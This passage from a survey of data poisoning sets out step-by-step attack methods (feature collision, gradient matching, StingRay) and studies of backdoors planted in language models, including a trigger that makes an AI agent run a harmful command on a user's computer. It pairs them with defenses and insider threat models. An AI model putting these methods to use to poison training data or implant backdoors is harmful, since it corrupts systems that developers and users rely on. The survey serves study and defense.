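The double bars denote the length of the vector. The attacker starts with copies of random clean images and repeatedly adjusts their pixels to shorten it. Because w̃ never changes, the attacker computes g_clean only once and doesn't retrain the network during the search. However, even if the gradient is zero at w̃, a neural network may settle elsewhere. Lu, Kamath and Yu therefore trained each network from scratch on the combined data to measure the damage.

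They also proved that some bad weights are unreachable on a small budget. In logistic regression, multiply each weight in w̃ by the matching entry of a record's gradient and add up the products. However extreme its features, a poisoned record cannot bring this sum below about −0.28, because a record that fits w̃ very well has almost no loss left with which to pull. If c is the average of the same sum over the clean data, the attacker needs

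ε ≥ c / 0.28

When c is also 0.28, the threshold is one poisoned record for every clean one. Below it, no poison can make training arrive at w̃. Squared-error regression has no such protection if inputs and answers can be arbitrarily large, because the pull of an extreme record is then unlimited.

In the image experiments, the estimated thresholds ranged from 98% to 248% of the clean data. Much smaller budgets caused most of the damage, because training could end partway to w̃. The table gives losses in percentage points and budgets as a share of the number of clean images. The last column shows the attack from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, one of the strongest until then.

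| Model and images | Clean accuracy | Loss at 3% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 100% | Earlier attack at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 2.79 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 |

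These losses are partly due to poison that is easy to tell from real data. When the researchers clipped the poison to the range of values in the clean images, the convolutional network lost 5.87 points at 3% instead of 9.55. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, found a larger difference with a frozen extractor, where requiring the poison to resemble clean images cut the loss from 29.54 points to 2.50. Gradient cancelling also requires the clean training data and the model's architecture, which an insider with read access may have but few outsiders would.

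Other work studies damage done early in training. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that in tests on MNIST, crafted samples left substantial accuracy losses after five passes through the training data, although in one condition the loss had mostly disappeared by then. Choosing which clean examples the network trained on first also lowered accuracy.

### Changing every record slightly

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to let people post photographs online without companies training models on them. The method adds faint noise to every training image and leaves the labels correct. No pixel changes by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is too little for people to notice.

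Training learns little from an image whose loss is already close to zero, because such an image has almost no gradient. The method therefore looks for noise that makes the loss small. For an image x with label y and noise δ, it solves

choose w to minimise the average over the training set of [ min over δ of ℓ( f(x + δ, w), y ) ]

A program alternates between training a stand-in network for a few steps and adjusting the noise. It stops when the network makes few errors on the noisy images. A different network later trained on these images relies on the noise and fails on clean images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images classified 19.93% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.77% after normal training. A simpler version, with one noise pattern for each class, lowered accuracy to 16.42%.

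Random noise of the same strength did little harm when every image received a different pattern. Adding the same random pattern to every image in a class was effective, because the network could identify the class from the pattern, but a developer could avoid much of the harm by stopping training early.

Unlearnable examples do so much damage because no clean records remain to counteract them. Lu, Yang and colleagues describe the poisoning budget as infinite for this reason. Each change is small, but in the main experiments the attack altered every image in the training set. An engineer who maintains the script that resizes all the images could therefore mount it, but someone who contributes 3% of them could not. If that script also added the class patterns to the test images, the model would probably score well on the test but poorly on unaltered photographs.

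Adversarial training gives developers a partial remedy. It repeatedly alters each training image to make the model's loss as high as possible, then trains the model on the result. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that a model trained this way can still learn from the protected images, and proposed stronger noise designed to resist adversarial training.

### General damage to generative models

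Mohus, Li and Yang write in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) that poisoning the training data of image generators and language models mostly causes a broad loss of quality. Measurements of general damage to large language models are scarce. Mohus and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 documents can manipulate a language model, regardless of the size of the model or its dataset. That experiment planted a backdoor, so the figure does not show what it would take to make a chatbot worse overall.

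The number of poisoned documents needed to spoil a model's ordinary answers should rise as the dataset grows, because all the ordinary text counteracts the poison. The number needed for an attack that uses a trigger should depend less on the dataset's size, because clean text seldom contains the trigger, so little of it counteracts what the model learns from the poison.

### Testing accuracy

A held-out test estimates the average error, so it will show the effect of a large indiscriminate attack before the model goes into use, if the attacker has no access to the test data. A filter whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on 2,000 test messages has clearly got worse. A one-point fall could be due to chance, because each measurement has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The developer also needs an earlier figure for comparison, which a company training its first filter won't have. A poor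 result also doesn't show which records caused it.

Accuracy can understate the harm when one answer is much more common than the other. In one dataset that Costa and colleagues used, 73% of the records belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class is right 73% of the time. With 15% poison, accuracy on that dataset fell by 18.5 points, while the model's Matthews correlation (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth) fell almost to zero.

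Some attacks barely affect the scores usually used to evaluate a model. In Khan and Abusaqer's tests, backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time, usually with little loss of accuracy on clean data. Mohus and colleagues changed how often two traits appeared together in generated images, while each trait remained as common as before and the images remained about as good. A quality score would not reveal this attack, even though it can affect a generator's output as a whole.

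### Removing outliers

The other common defense is to filter the records before training. A filter measures how unusual each record is, for instance by its distance from the average of its class, and discards the most extreme. This works against poisoned records whose strong influence on the model comes from unusual features. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested existing attacks against five such filters and found that none of the attacks got past the filters.

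The protection a filter can guarantee depends on the data, just as the vulnerability of an undefended model does. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. With this filter, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on the digits 1 and 7, even with 30% poison, and they calculated an approximate ceiling of 7% for any attack. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many irrelevant features, which let an attacker do harm with poison that doesn't look unusual.

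A real filter has to estimate the centres, often from the same data it is supposed to clean. Steinhardt and colleagues found that 30% poison could then shift both the filter and the classifier, and error on the digits reached 40%. With up to 5% poison, they could still guarantee that the digit classifier's error would stay low. A filter fitted to a trusted reference set avoids this weakness, provided the attacker cannot write to that set.

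Filters also undo only part of the damage from gradient cancelling. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested Sever, a defense that discards the records with the most unusual gradients. It reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss at 3% poison from 9.55 points to 5.55, but logistic regression's loss at 10% poison only from 63.83 points to 59.79.

In 2018, Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade the filters. With the filters running and 3% poisoned data, error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. Anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings, but an attacker can plan the poisoned records together, and each may look normal to the filter. The filters were automatic, so a person reading the records might still have noticed something odd. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test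 set and the training procedure, all of which an insider might learn through read access.

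## How targeted poisoning works

A targeted attacker, unlike an indiscriminate one, only has to outweigh the few clean records that determine the model's answer to one input. Suppose a rival wants a furniture company's spam filter to send a single order for forty chairs to the junk folder. Most of the company's stored mail has little effect on how the filter scores that order, so the rival has little to outweigh. The focused attack on SpamBayes exploited this by raising the spam scores of the words in one email. Large neural networks make targeted poisoning even easier, because they have enough weights to fit a wrong answer to one input while their other answers hardly change.

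The most direct method is to add the target x\* to the training set with the wrong label. Training then lowers the loss for that label on x\*, as the attacker intends. But the attacker must control the label to do this, and often can't, because reviewers check the labels or an outside source supplies them, as antivirus products do for malware. Much of the research is therefore about clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned records have the labels a careful annotator would give them.

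### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier built on a frozen feature extractor. Suppose the attacker wants it to label one photograph of a fish, x\*, as a dog. They take an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and look for a picture p that still resembles the dog but has the fish's features:

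choose p to minimise ‖ φ(p) − φ(x\*) ‖² + β ‖ p − b ‖²

The first term is small when the feature vectors of p and the fish are close together. The second is small when the pixels of p are close to those of the dog, and β sets how much this matters. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a copy of the dog picture.
2. They change its pixels slightly to bring its feature vector closer to the fish's.
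3. They move the pixels part of the way back towards the original dog picture, and repeat from step 2 until the two feature vectors nearly coincide.
4. The picture enters the training set, where an annotator labels it "dog".

The classifier now has to put p on the dog side of its boundary. Since the fish has almost the same feature vector as p, the boundary usually moves so that the fish is on the dog side too. The training set contains no correctly labelled copy of the fish that would prevent this.

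The attacker must have the target picture and know the feature extractor, including its weights, but doesn't need to see the training data. Many developers use publicly available extractors, so even an outsider may know enough.

Shafahi and colleagues trained a dog-and-fish classifier on 1,800 pictures plus one poisoned picture. They repeated this 1,099 times, using a different test picture as the target each time, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points. However, the classifier had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. They warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

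Feature collision works less well if training also adjusts the extractor. The network can then change its early layers so that the poisoned picture's features match those of other dogs again, without moving the fish's features. In tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, Shafahi and colleagues overcame this with about 50 poisoned pictures made from different originals, each with a faint image of the target blended in. The network couldn't easily separate all of them from the target, so the target's feature vector moved with them into the wrong class. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the wanted label was "dog".

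### Gradient matching

If the victim trains a network from scratch, the final feature extractor doesn't exist when the attacker prepares the poison. *MetaPoison* reported the first successful clean-label attacks under these conditions, but they required a great deal of computation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, put the amount at the equivalent of almost 8,900 passes through the training data, and proposed a method called gradient matching that needs less computation.

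Training on the target with the wrong label would push the weights in a particular direction. Gradient matching alters correctly labelled pictures so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. Let g\* be the gradient of the loss on x\* with the label the attacker wants, and let g_P be the total gradient of the poisoned pictures with their own labels. The attacker's problem is to

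choose the changes to the pictures to minimise 1 − (g\* · g_P) / ( ‖g\*‖ ‖g_P‖ )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a model with two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (6, 8) give a value of 1 even though the second is twice as long. The method compares only direction because gradients vary greatly in length during training.

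1. The attacker obtains a clean trained network of the same type as the victim's and computes g\* at its weights.
2. They pick some training pictures from the class they want the model to give, and add small random changes.
3. They compute g_P after randomly shifting, cropping or flipping the pictures, as the victim probably will during training.
4. They adjust the pixels to bring the gradients closer together, keeping every change below a fixed limit, and repeat from step 3.
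5. They run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

The attacker must know the target and the victim's architecture, and be able to alter the chosen pictures. They don't need the victim's initial weights, the order in which training uses the records, or the rest of the dataset. In that respect the method is less demanding than gradient cancelling.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, ordinary training will also lower the attacker's loss. The attack aligns them at only one set of weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. In a test on a ResNet-18, though, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

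The table shows how often four methods succeeded against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 when the attacker altered 1% of the training images. Bullseye polytope is a later form of feature collision that surrounds the target in feature space with a group of poisoned images.

| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
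| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Each figure is based on only ten targets, with eight newly trained networks per target. The method also scales to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, where altering 0.05% of the pictures gave an 80% success rate against a ResNet-18.

Knowing the victim's architecture helps the attacker a great deal. In a separate benchmark with smaller pixel changes, poison that Geiping and colleagues made with a ResNet-18 worked on 45% of targets when the victim also used a ResNet-18, but on only 8% when the victim used a VGG11, a different type of network. Making the poison with six networks of three types, including VGG11, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore partly compensate by using several types of network to make the poison.

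### Easy and hard targets

Averages like these are a poor guide to how often an attack on a particular target will succeed. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make networks assign each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes to each of the nine other classes. They tested all 900 attacks on eight newly trained networks, with a poison budget of 1% of the training set, or 500 pictures. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 528 of the attacks (58.67%) succeeded every time, while 157 (17.44%) succeeded less than 40% of the time.

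An attack counted as successful only if the network output the wrong class that the attacker had chosen. The attacker knew the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure, so these figures probably overstate what an outsider could do. They are closer to what an insider with broad read access might achieve.

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict these differences without running an attack. Their first measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), shows how consistently clean networks classify an input correctly during training:

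EPA = the share of correct answers to x\* over M clean training runs, checked after each of N passes through the data

One study trained networks without poison in 100 runs of 40 passes each, giving 4,000 answers for each CIFAR-10 picture. One picture of a car received the right answer 3,995 times, an EPA (share of right answers) of 0.9988, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. Another picture received the right answer 2,710 times, and attacks on it succeeded 90% of the time. If networks give inconsistent answers for a picture even without poison, a slight effect from poisoned data can change their answer.

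Xu and colleagues then compared the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Part of this gap may come from pictures that clean networks already get wrong. But a large gap remained in a test with a frozen extractor that used only pictures every clean network classified correctly. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA pictures and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, far below its perfect score on dogs and fish.

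Attacks on high-EPA pictures, the harder targets, succeeded less often than attacks on low-EPA pictures even with ten times the budget. In a test with ten pictures of each kind, attacks on low-EPA pictures succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%. Attacks on high-EPA pictures succeeded 63.8% of the time with a budget of 1% and 72.5% with 5%.

EPA is much better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary inputs. Among 200 randomly chosen pictures of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. It also failed on the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset, where, in one comparison, attacks succeeded more often on high-EPA pictures (65.6%) than on low-EPA ones (25%). Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training pictures per class were too few for the networks' predictions to be stable.

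EPA also doesn't depend on which wrong answer the attacker wants. Their second measure, poisoning distance, does. It imagines a single training step on the target with the wanted label y′, and finds how large that step must be to change the model's answer:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with weights ŵ − η·g\* answers y′

A small δ predicts an easy attack. For pictures of ships, the easiest wrong class to produce had an average δ of 0.085 and a success rate of 93%, compared with 0.119 and 67% for the hardest. δ ranked the easiest and hardest wrong classes correctly for eight of the ten classes, but the averages were close together and individual pictures varied widely.

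Xu and colleagues also estimated the minimum amount of poison needed to reach the same altered weights, using a theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu that some weights are unreachable with only a small amount. This estimate, too, ranked eight of the ten classes correctly. It applies only to those particular weights, though, and others might produce the same wrong answer with less poison.

These results matter most to an attacker who cannot choose the target. A rival who wants to block one specific, ordinary-looking order may find it hard to target, whereas an attacker who would settle for any of a hundred orders can pick the easiest.

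### Planting a trigger with a fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

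With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This fits the idea that clean text does little to counteract a backdoor.

The number of poisoned records also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

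The finding is easy to overstate. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and useless for most purposes except disruption. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and in the language-switching test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could get 250 documents past a developer's filters. The result also doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's answer to an input without a trigger.

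In 2026 work that fills some of these gaps, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pre-training that made an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived three rounds of clean post-training. Poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. The 4-billion-parameter model had 32 attempts at each prompt. It produced the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in the user's work, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string inserted by the attacker. In the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, the natural trigger worked for 13.1% of prompts.

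Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that planting a harmful action that survives post-training takes far more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish. Since all their models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

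*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that implanting a backdoor through fine-tuning takes a constant number of poisoned examples, but its number is higher, so the number depends on the behaviour being implanted. In 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter agent, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, largely regardless of the number of clean ones.

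For changes that need no trigger, the share of poison may matter instead. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a model a general liking for Catholicism and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Similarly, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses how the loss of a model's overall quality depends on the poison rate. Clean examples can counteract both kinds of change.

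### Why accuracy tests and filters miss these attacks

One extra mistake barely changes average accuracy, and the target may not be in the test set at all. The side effects of a targeted attack are small too. Shafahi and colleagues found that accuracy on 1,099 test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 points, about one standard error. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted also had little effect on general performance. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

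Developers can instead test the inputs that matter most to them. Xu and colleagues recommend ranking inputs by EPA and giving the least stable ones extra protection, such as manual inspection. Developers can't do this for inputs they don't have yet, such as next week's order for forty chairs.

Geiping and colleagues found that their poisoned images were distributed in feature space much like clean ones, so filters that detect outliers in the training data did little better than guessing. They also tested differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of each record. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

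### Certifying one prediction by voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee for individual predictions. The method splits the training set into k separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and gives the answer with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each record to a group based only on the record's contents, so adding or deleting one record changes one group and at most one vote.

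Suppose the furniture company trains 25 classifiers to sort mail, and they vote on the chair order:

| | Orders | Invoices | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| After 4 votes move from orders to invoices | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| After 5 votes move | 11 | 12 | 2 |

Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so the certificate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Here the lead is 9, so the certificate is 4, and no set of four insertions or deletions can change the answer. Editing a record counts as two changes because it removes one record and adds another, possibly in a different group. The certificate therefore covers any two edited messages.

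The developer doesn't need a clean training set to compute this. If the votes come from a set that contains up to four added messages, the certificate guarantees that training without them would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only the effect of the poison. The guarantee by Steinhardt and colleagues limits only the average error, so it doesn't protect any particular message.

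The method loses accuracy because each classifier sees only a fraction of the data. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, it answered correctly 70.16% of the time, and for half the test pictures the answer was correct and certified against at least nine insertions or deletions. That would cover an attack that adds a single picture. The gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 500 pictures, which count as 1,000 insertions and deletions. Such an attack might still fail against the voting classifiers, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it would.

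The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let each classifier learn features from all the pictures, without labels, and use only the labels from its own group. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02%, and half the pictures were certifiably safe against 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each record in several classifiers in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting methods of this kind that use the most data-efficient learner come within a constant factor of the best possible protection. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long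 as the trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data.

Applying the method to large language models would be very expensive. A certificate cannot exceed half the number of classifiers, so tolerating 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the text.

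## What an insider can read and what an insider can write

An investigator who knows only that an attacker was an insider can't infer much about which poisoning attacks that person could have carried out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, a definition given in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). At the furniture company, that includes a driver who has never seen the spam filter and an engineer who left last year. Restricting the term to people with authorised access to the training pipeline helps, but their permissions still differ widely. A temporary worker may label fifty emails a day and see nothing else, while an engineer may be able to overwrite the finished filter.

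It is more useful to go through the pipeline part by part and record what a person can read and what they can write.

| Part of the pipeline | What read access helps with | What write access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Finding records similar to a target | Adding, altering or deleting records |
| Labels | Finding records that already have the wanted label | Mislabelling records |
| Feature map and stored vectors | Working out what the learning algorithm will receive | Changing vectors while the raw data stays the same |
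| Training code and settings | Training a realistic copy of the model | Changing the loss function or the order of the records |
| Weights | Calculating exact gradients | Changing the model directly |
| Test data and filters | Predicting what the checks will detect | Weakening the checks |

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) similarly lists 15 parts of a production system that need protection, including the labelling process, the feature store and the database of finished models. It lists an attacker's access separately from the attacker's knowledge, but most of its 11 kinds of access, such as "training data access", don't distinguish reading from writing.

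*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker at a time, such as an employee or a customer. Answers about what the attacker can do get values from 0 to 1, which allows for partial access. Two employees with different permissions would still need separate questionnaires.

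### The FAIL model

Researchers have also described attackers inconsistently. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) pointed out that one study's "black-box" attacker knew every feature, while another's knew only the raw data. They proposed describing attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. Let (v₁, …, v_d) be a record's feature vector. An instance is a training record.

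| Dimension | Formal definition |
|---|---|
| Features | R = { vⱼ : the attacker can read vⱼ } |
| Algorithm | A′ = the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to prepare the poison |
| Instances | S′ = the labelled training records available to the attacker |
| Leverage | W = { vⱼ : the attacker can modify vⱼ } |

Features, Algorithm and Instances describe what the attacker knows, and Leverage describes what they can change. The attacker trains a substitute model by running the algorithm A′ on the training set S′ with the features they can read (R), then prepares poison by changing the features they can write (W). The victim trains its model with its own algorithm, training set and full list of features. The poison transfers if it works on the victim's model as well as on the substitute.

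Suppose a security company trains a detector for harmful Android apps on four features:

- v₁: whether the app asks for permission to change the phone's contacts
- v₂: whether it asks for permission to see the Wi-Fi status
- v₃: whether its code switches Wi-Fi on
- v₄: a reputation score that the company calculates from its customers' phones and doesn't disclose

An outside developer who has read published research on such detectors knows the first three, so R = {v₁, v₂, v₃}. The developer can easily add permissions to an app's manifest, the file that declares them, but changing the code might break the app, so W = {v₁, v₂}. The developer guesses a linear support vector machine for A′ and downloads a public collection of labelled apps for S′. They can't use the resulting substitute model to learn how the reputation score will affect the result.

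People inside the company can read and change different sets of features. A data scientist with read-only access to the feature store knows all four features, but W is still {v₁, v₂}, because the data scientist can submit an app just as the developer can. An engineer who runs the reputation service can change v₄ for thousands of apps. Someone with write access to the feature store can change all four features.

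An attacker may also be able to change a feature without knowing that it exists. For example, the outside developer may raise an app's reputation score by getting the app installed on many phones.

### The StingRay attack

Suciu and colleagues designed a targeted clean-label attack, StingRay, that they could test with different amounts of knowledge and leverage. In the malware example, the attacker has written a harmful app and wants the detector to pass it. An antivirus service labels the training data, so the attacker cannot choose the labels. The attack works as follows:

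1. The attacker trains a substitute detector.
2. They find a harmless app whose feature vector is fairly close to that of the harmful one.
3. They add a few of the harmful app's features to it, such as some of its permissions. The result should still count as harmless.
4. They discard the altered app if it affects the substitute too strongly by itself.
5. They repeat from step 2, adding different features each time, until the substitute passes the harmful app or they reach a fixed limit.
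6. They go ahead only if the substitute still works well on other apps.

Each altered app trains the detector to treat a few of the target's features as harmless, and together the apps cover enough of those features to change how the detector classifies the target.

The attack depends on the altered apps being labelled harmless, so the researchers built real ones and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Of 25,482 attempts, 5,850 failed to produce a valid app, an example of the inverse feature-mapping problem, the difficulty of finding a real object with a wanted feature vector. VirusTotal already labelled some of the original apps harmful. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals it labelled harmless, it labelled 89% harmless too.

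Suciu and colleagues then ran 1,717 attacks on their own version of Drebin, a published Android malware detector that uses a linear support vector machine and 545,333 features. With full knowledge and leverage, the attack succeeded half the time and hardly affected the detector's overall performance. It could use up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set, but used 77 on average. RONI, the defense that discards records if they lower accuracy, detected none of the poison in the 97 successful attacks on which it finished running. A version of RONI that was given the misclassified app corrected 15% of these errors.

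### Success with less knowledge and leverage

The next table shows the results on Drebin for restricted attackers. "Expected" is the share of attacks that worked on the attacker's substitute, and "Actual" is the share that also worked on the real detector. These runs left out step 4.

| Attacker's situation | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and leverage | 50% | 50% |
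| Features: knows 60% of them | 77% | 12% |
| Features: knows 20% of them | 79% | 3% |
| Algorithm: uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Algorithm: doesn't know the victim's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Instances: knows 10% of the training set | 69% | 27% |
| Instances: has 43,865 similar apps, but none of the victim's | 36% | 29% |
| Leverage: can change only manifest features (about 40%) | 32% | 32% |
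| Leverage and Instances: manifest features only, knows 10% of the training set | 49% | 16% |

Hiding features protected the detector far more than hiding the algorithm or the data. The attacker also couldn't tell that the attack would fail. When the attacker knew a fifth of the features, the attack worked on the substitute model 79% of the time, probably because the substitute had so little information about the target that a few altered apps could mislead it. The real detector could still recognise the target by the other features.

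Keeping features secret therefore protects companies against outsiders, but much less against their own staff. A data scientist who can read the full feature list, and who also knows the algorithm and the data, is in the same position as the attacker in the first row. The secrecy test hid features at random. A company would more likely hide whole groups of them, such as all its reputation scores, and the effect could be larger or smaller.

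Limits on leverage constrain even an attacker who knows everything. When such an attacker could change only manifest features, the success rate fell from 50% to 32%. In their conference slides, Suciu and colleagues call the 50% figure a 36% overestimate of the practical threat (the 18-point difference is 36% of 50).

Two other experiments show how much leverage can matter. The first attacked a system that used Twitter posts and vulnerability databases to predict whether hackers would exploit a software flaw. The attacker could post tweets about flaws already in the training set, but could not add flaws or edit the databases. Even with full knowledge, the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. The second attacked a system that used signs of poor security, such as blacklist entries, to predict which organisations would suffer a data breach. This attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker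 could change few of the features that track these signs over time, and 63% of the time when they could change more.

Restricting the attacker's knowledge and leverage made little difference on an image classifier. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and leverage, and between 62% and 78% of the time in ten restricted settings. With 100 targets per setting, chance could explain much of that variation. The attacker's substitute network was also similar to the victim's. In one setting it had just one layer fewer, so that setting was a weak test of an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm.

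### Later evidence on limited knowledge

These results date from 2018 and come from small systems. The image classifier was right only 78% of the time on clean data. Later evidence on how much an attacker needs to know is mixed.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks generally transfer well between models, because different models have similar decision boundaries. In gradient-matching experiments by Geiping and colleagues, however, the poison seldom worked on a type of network that they hadn't used to prepare it. This differs from StingRay's results on images, probably because the networks in Geiping and colleagues' experiments were more mismatched.

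Some attacks on language models need almost no knowledge of the victim. Draganov and colleagues report that theirs works regardless of which model generates the poisoned data and which model trains on it. It also survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every record. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted required no substitute model. GovCIO's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* reports that when an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy came out, co-author Alina Oprea said that most attacks on AI systems need minimum knowledge and that a few dozen training samples can be enough for poisoning. That description fits the Drebin attacks poorly, because a few dozen samples were often enough only for an attacker who knew the features.

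Researchers still use the same labels for very different attackers. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* uses "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, but not the defense. In FAIL terms, this attacker has full knowledge. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) is more specific, giving its attacker a substitute that differs from the victim's model in one respect at a time: the architecture, the training settings or the amount of training data. An insider seldom fits either description, because permissions tend to depend on a person's job. For example, an engineer might know the architecture and settings exactly but have no access to customers' data.

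### What FAIL leaves out

FAIL describes write access only in terms of features. Its Algorithm dimension covers whether the attacker knows the training method and the weights, but not whether the attacker can change either. This made sense for the outsiders Suciu and colleagues had in mind. But an engineer who can rewrite the training code may not need to modify any features. Insiders do interfere at this stage. In 2024, the Chinese technology company ByteDance dismissed an intern for disrupting model training.

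NIST lists six capabilities, which cover more of the pipeline:

| NIST's capability | What the attacker can do | Nearest part of FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training records | Leverage |
| Label limit | Poison data without control over its labels | None, though StingRay assumes this limit |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | None |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm's code, including its random number generator or outside libraries | None |
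| Testing data control | Change the inputs that the finished model receives | Leverage |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the answers | None, though FAIL allows a limit on queries |

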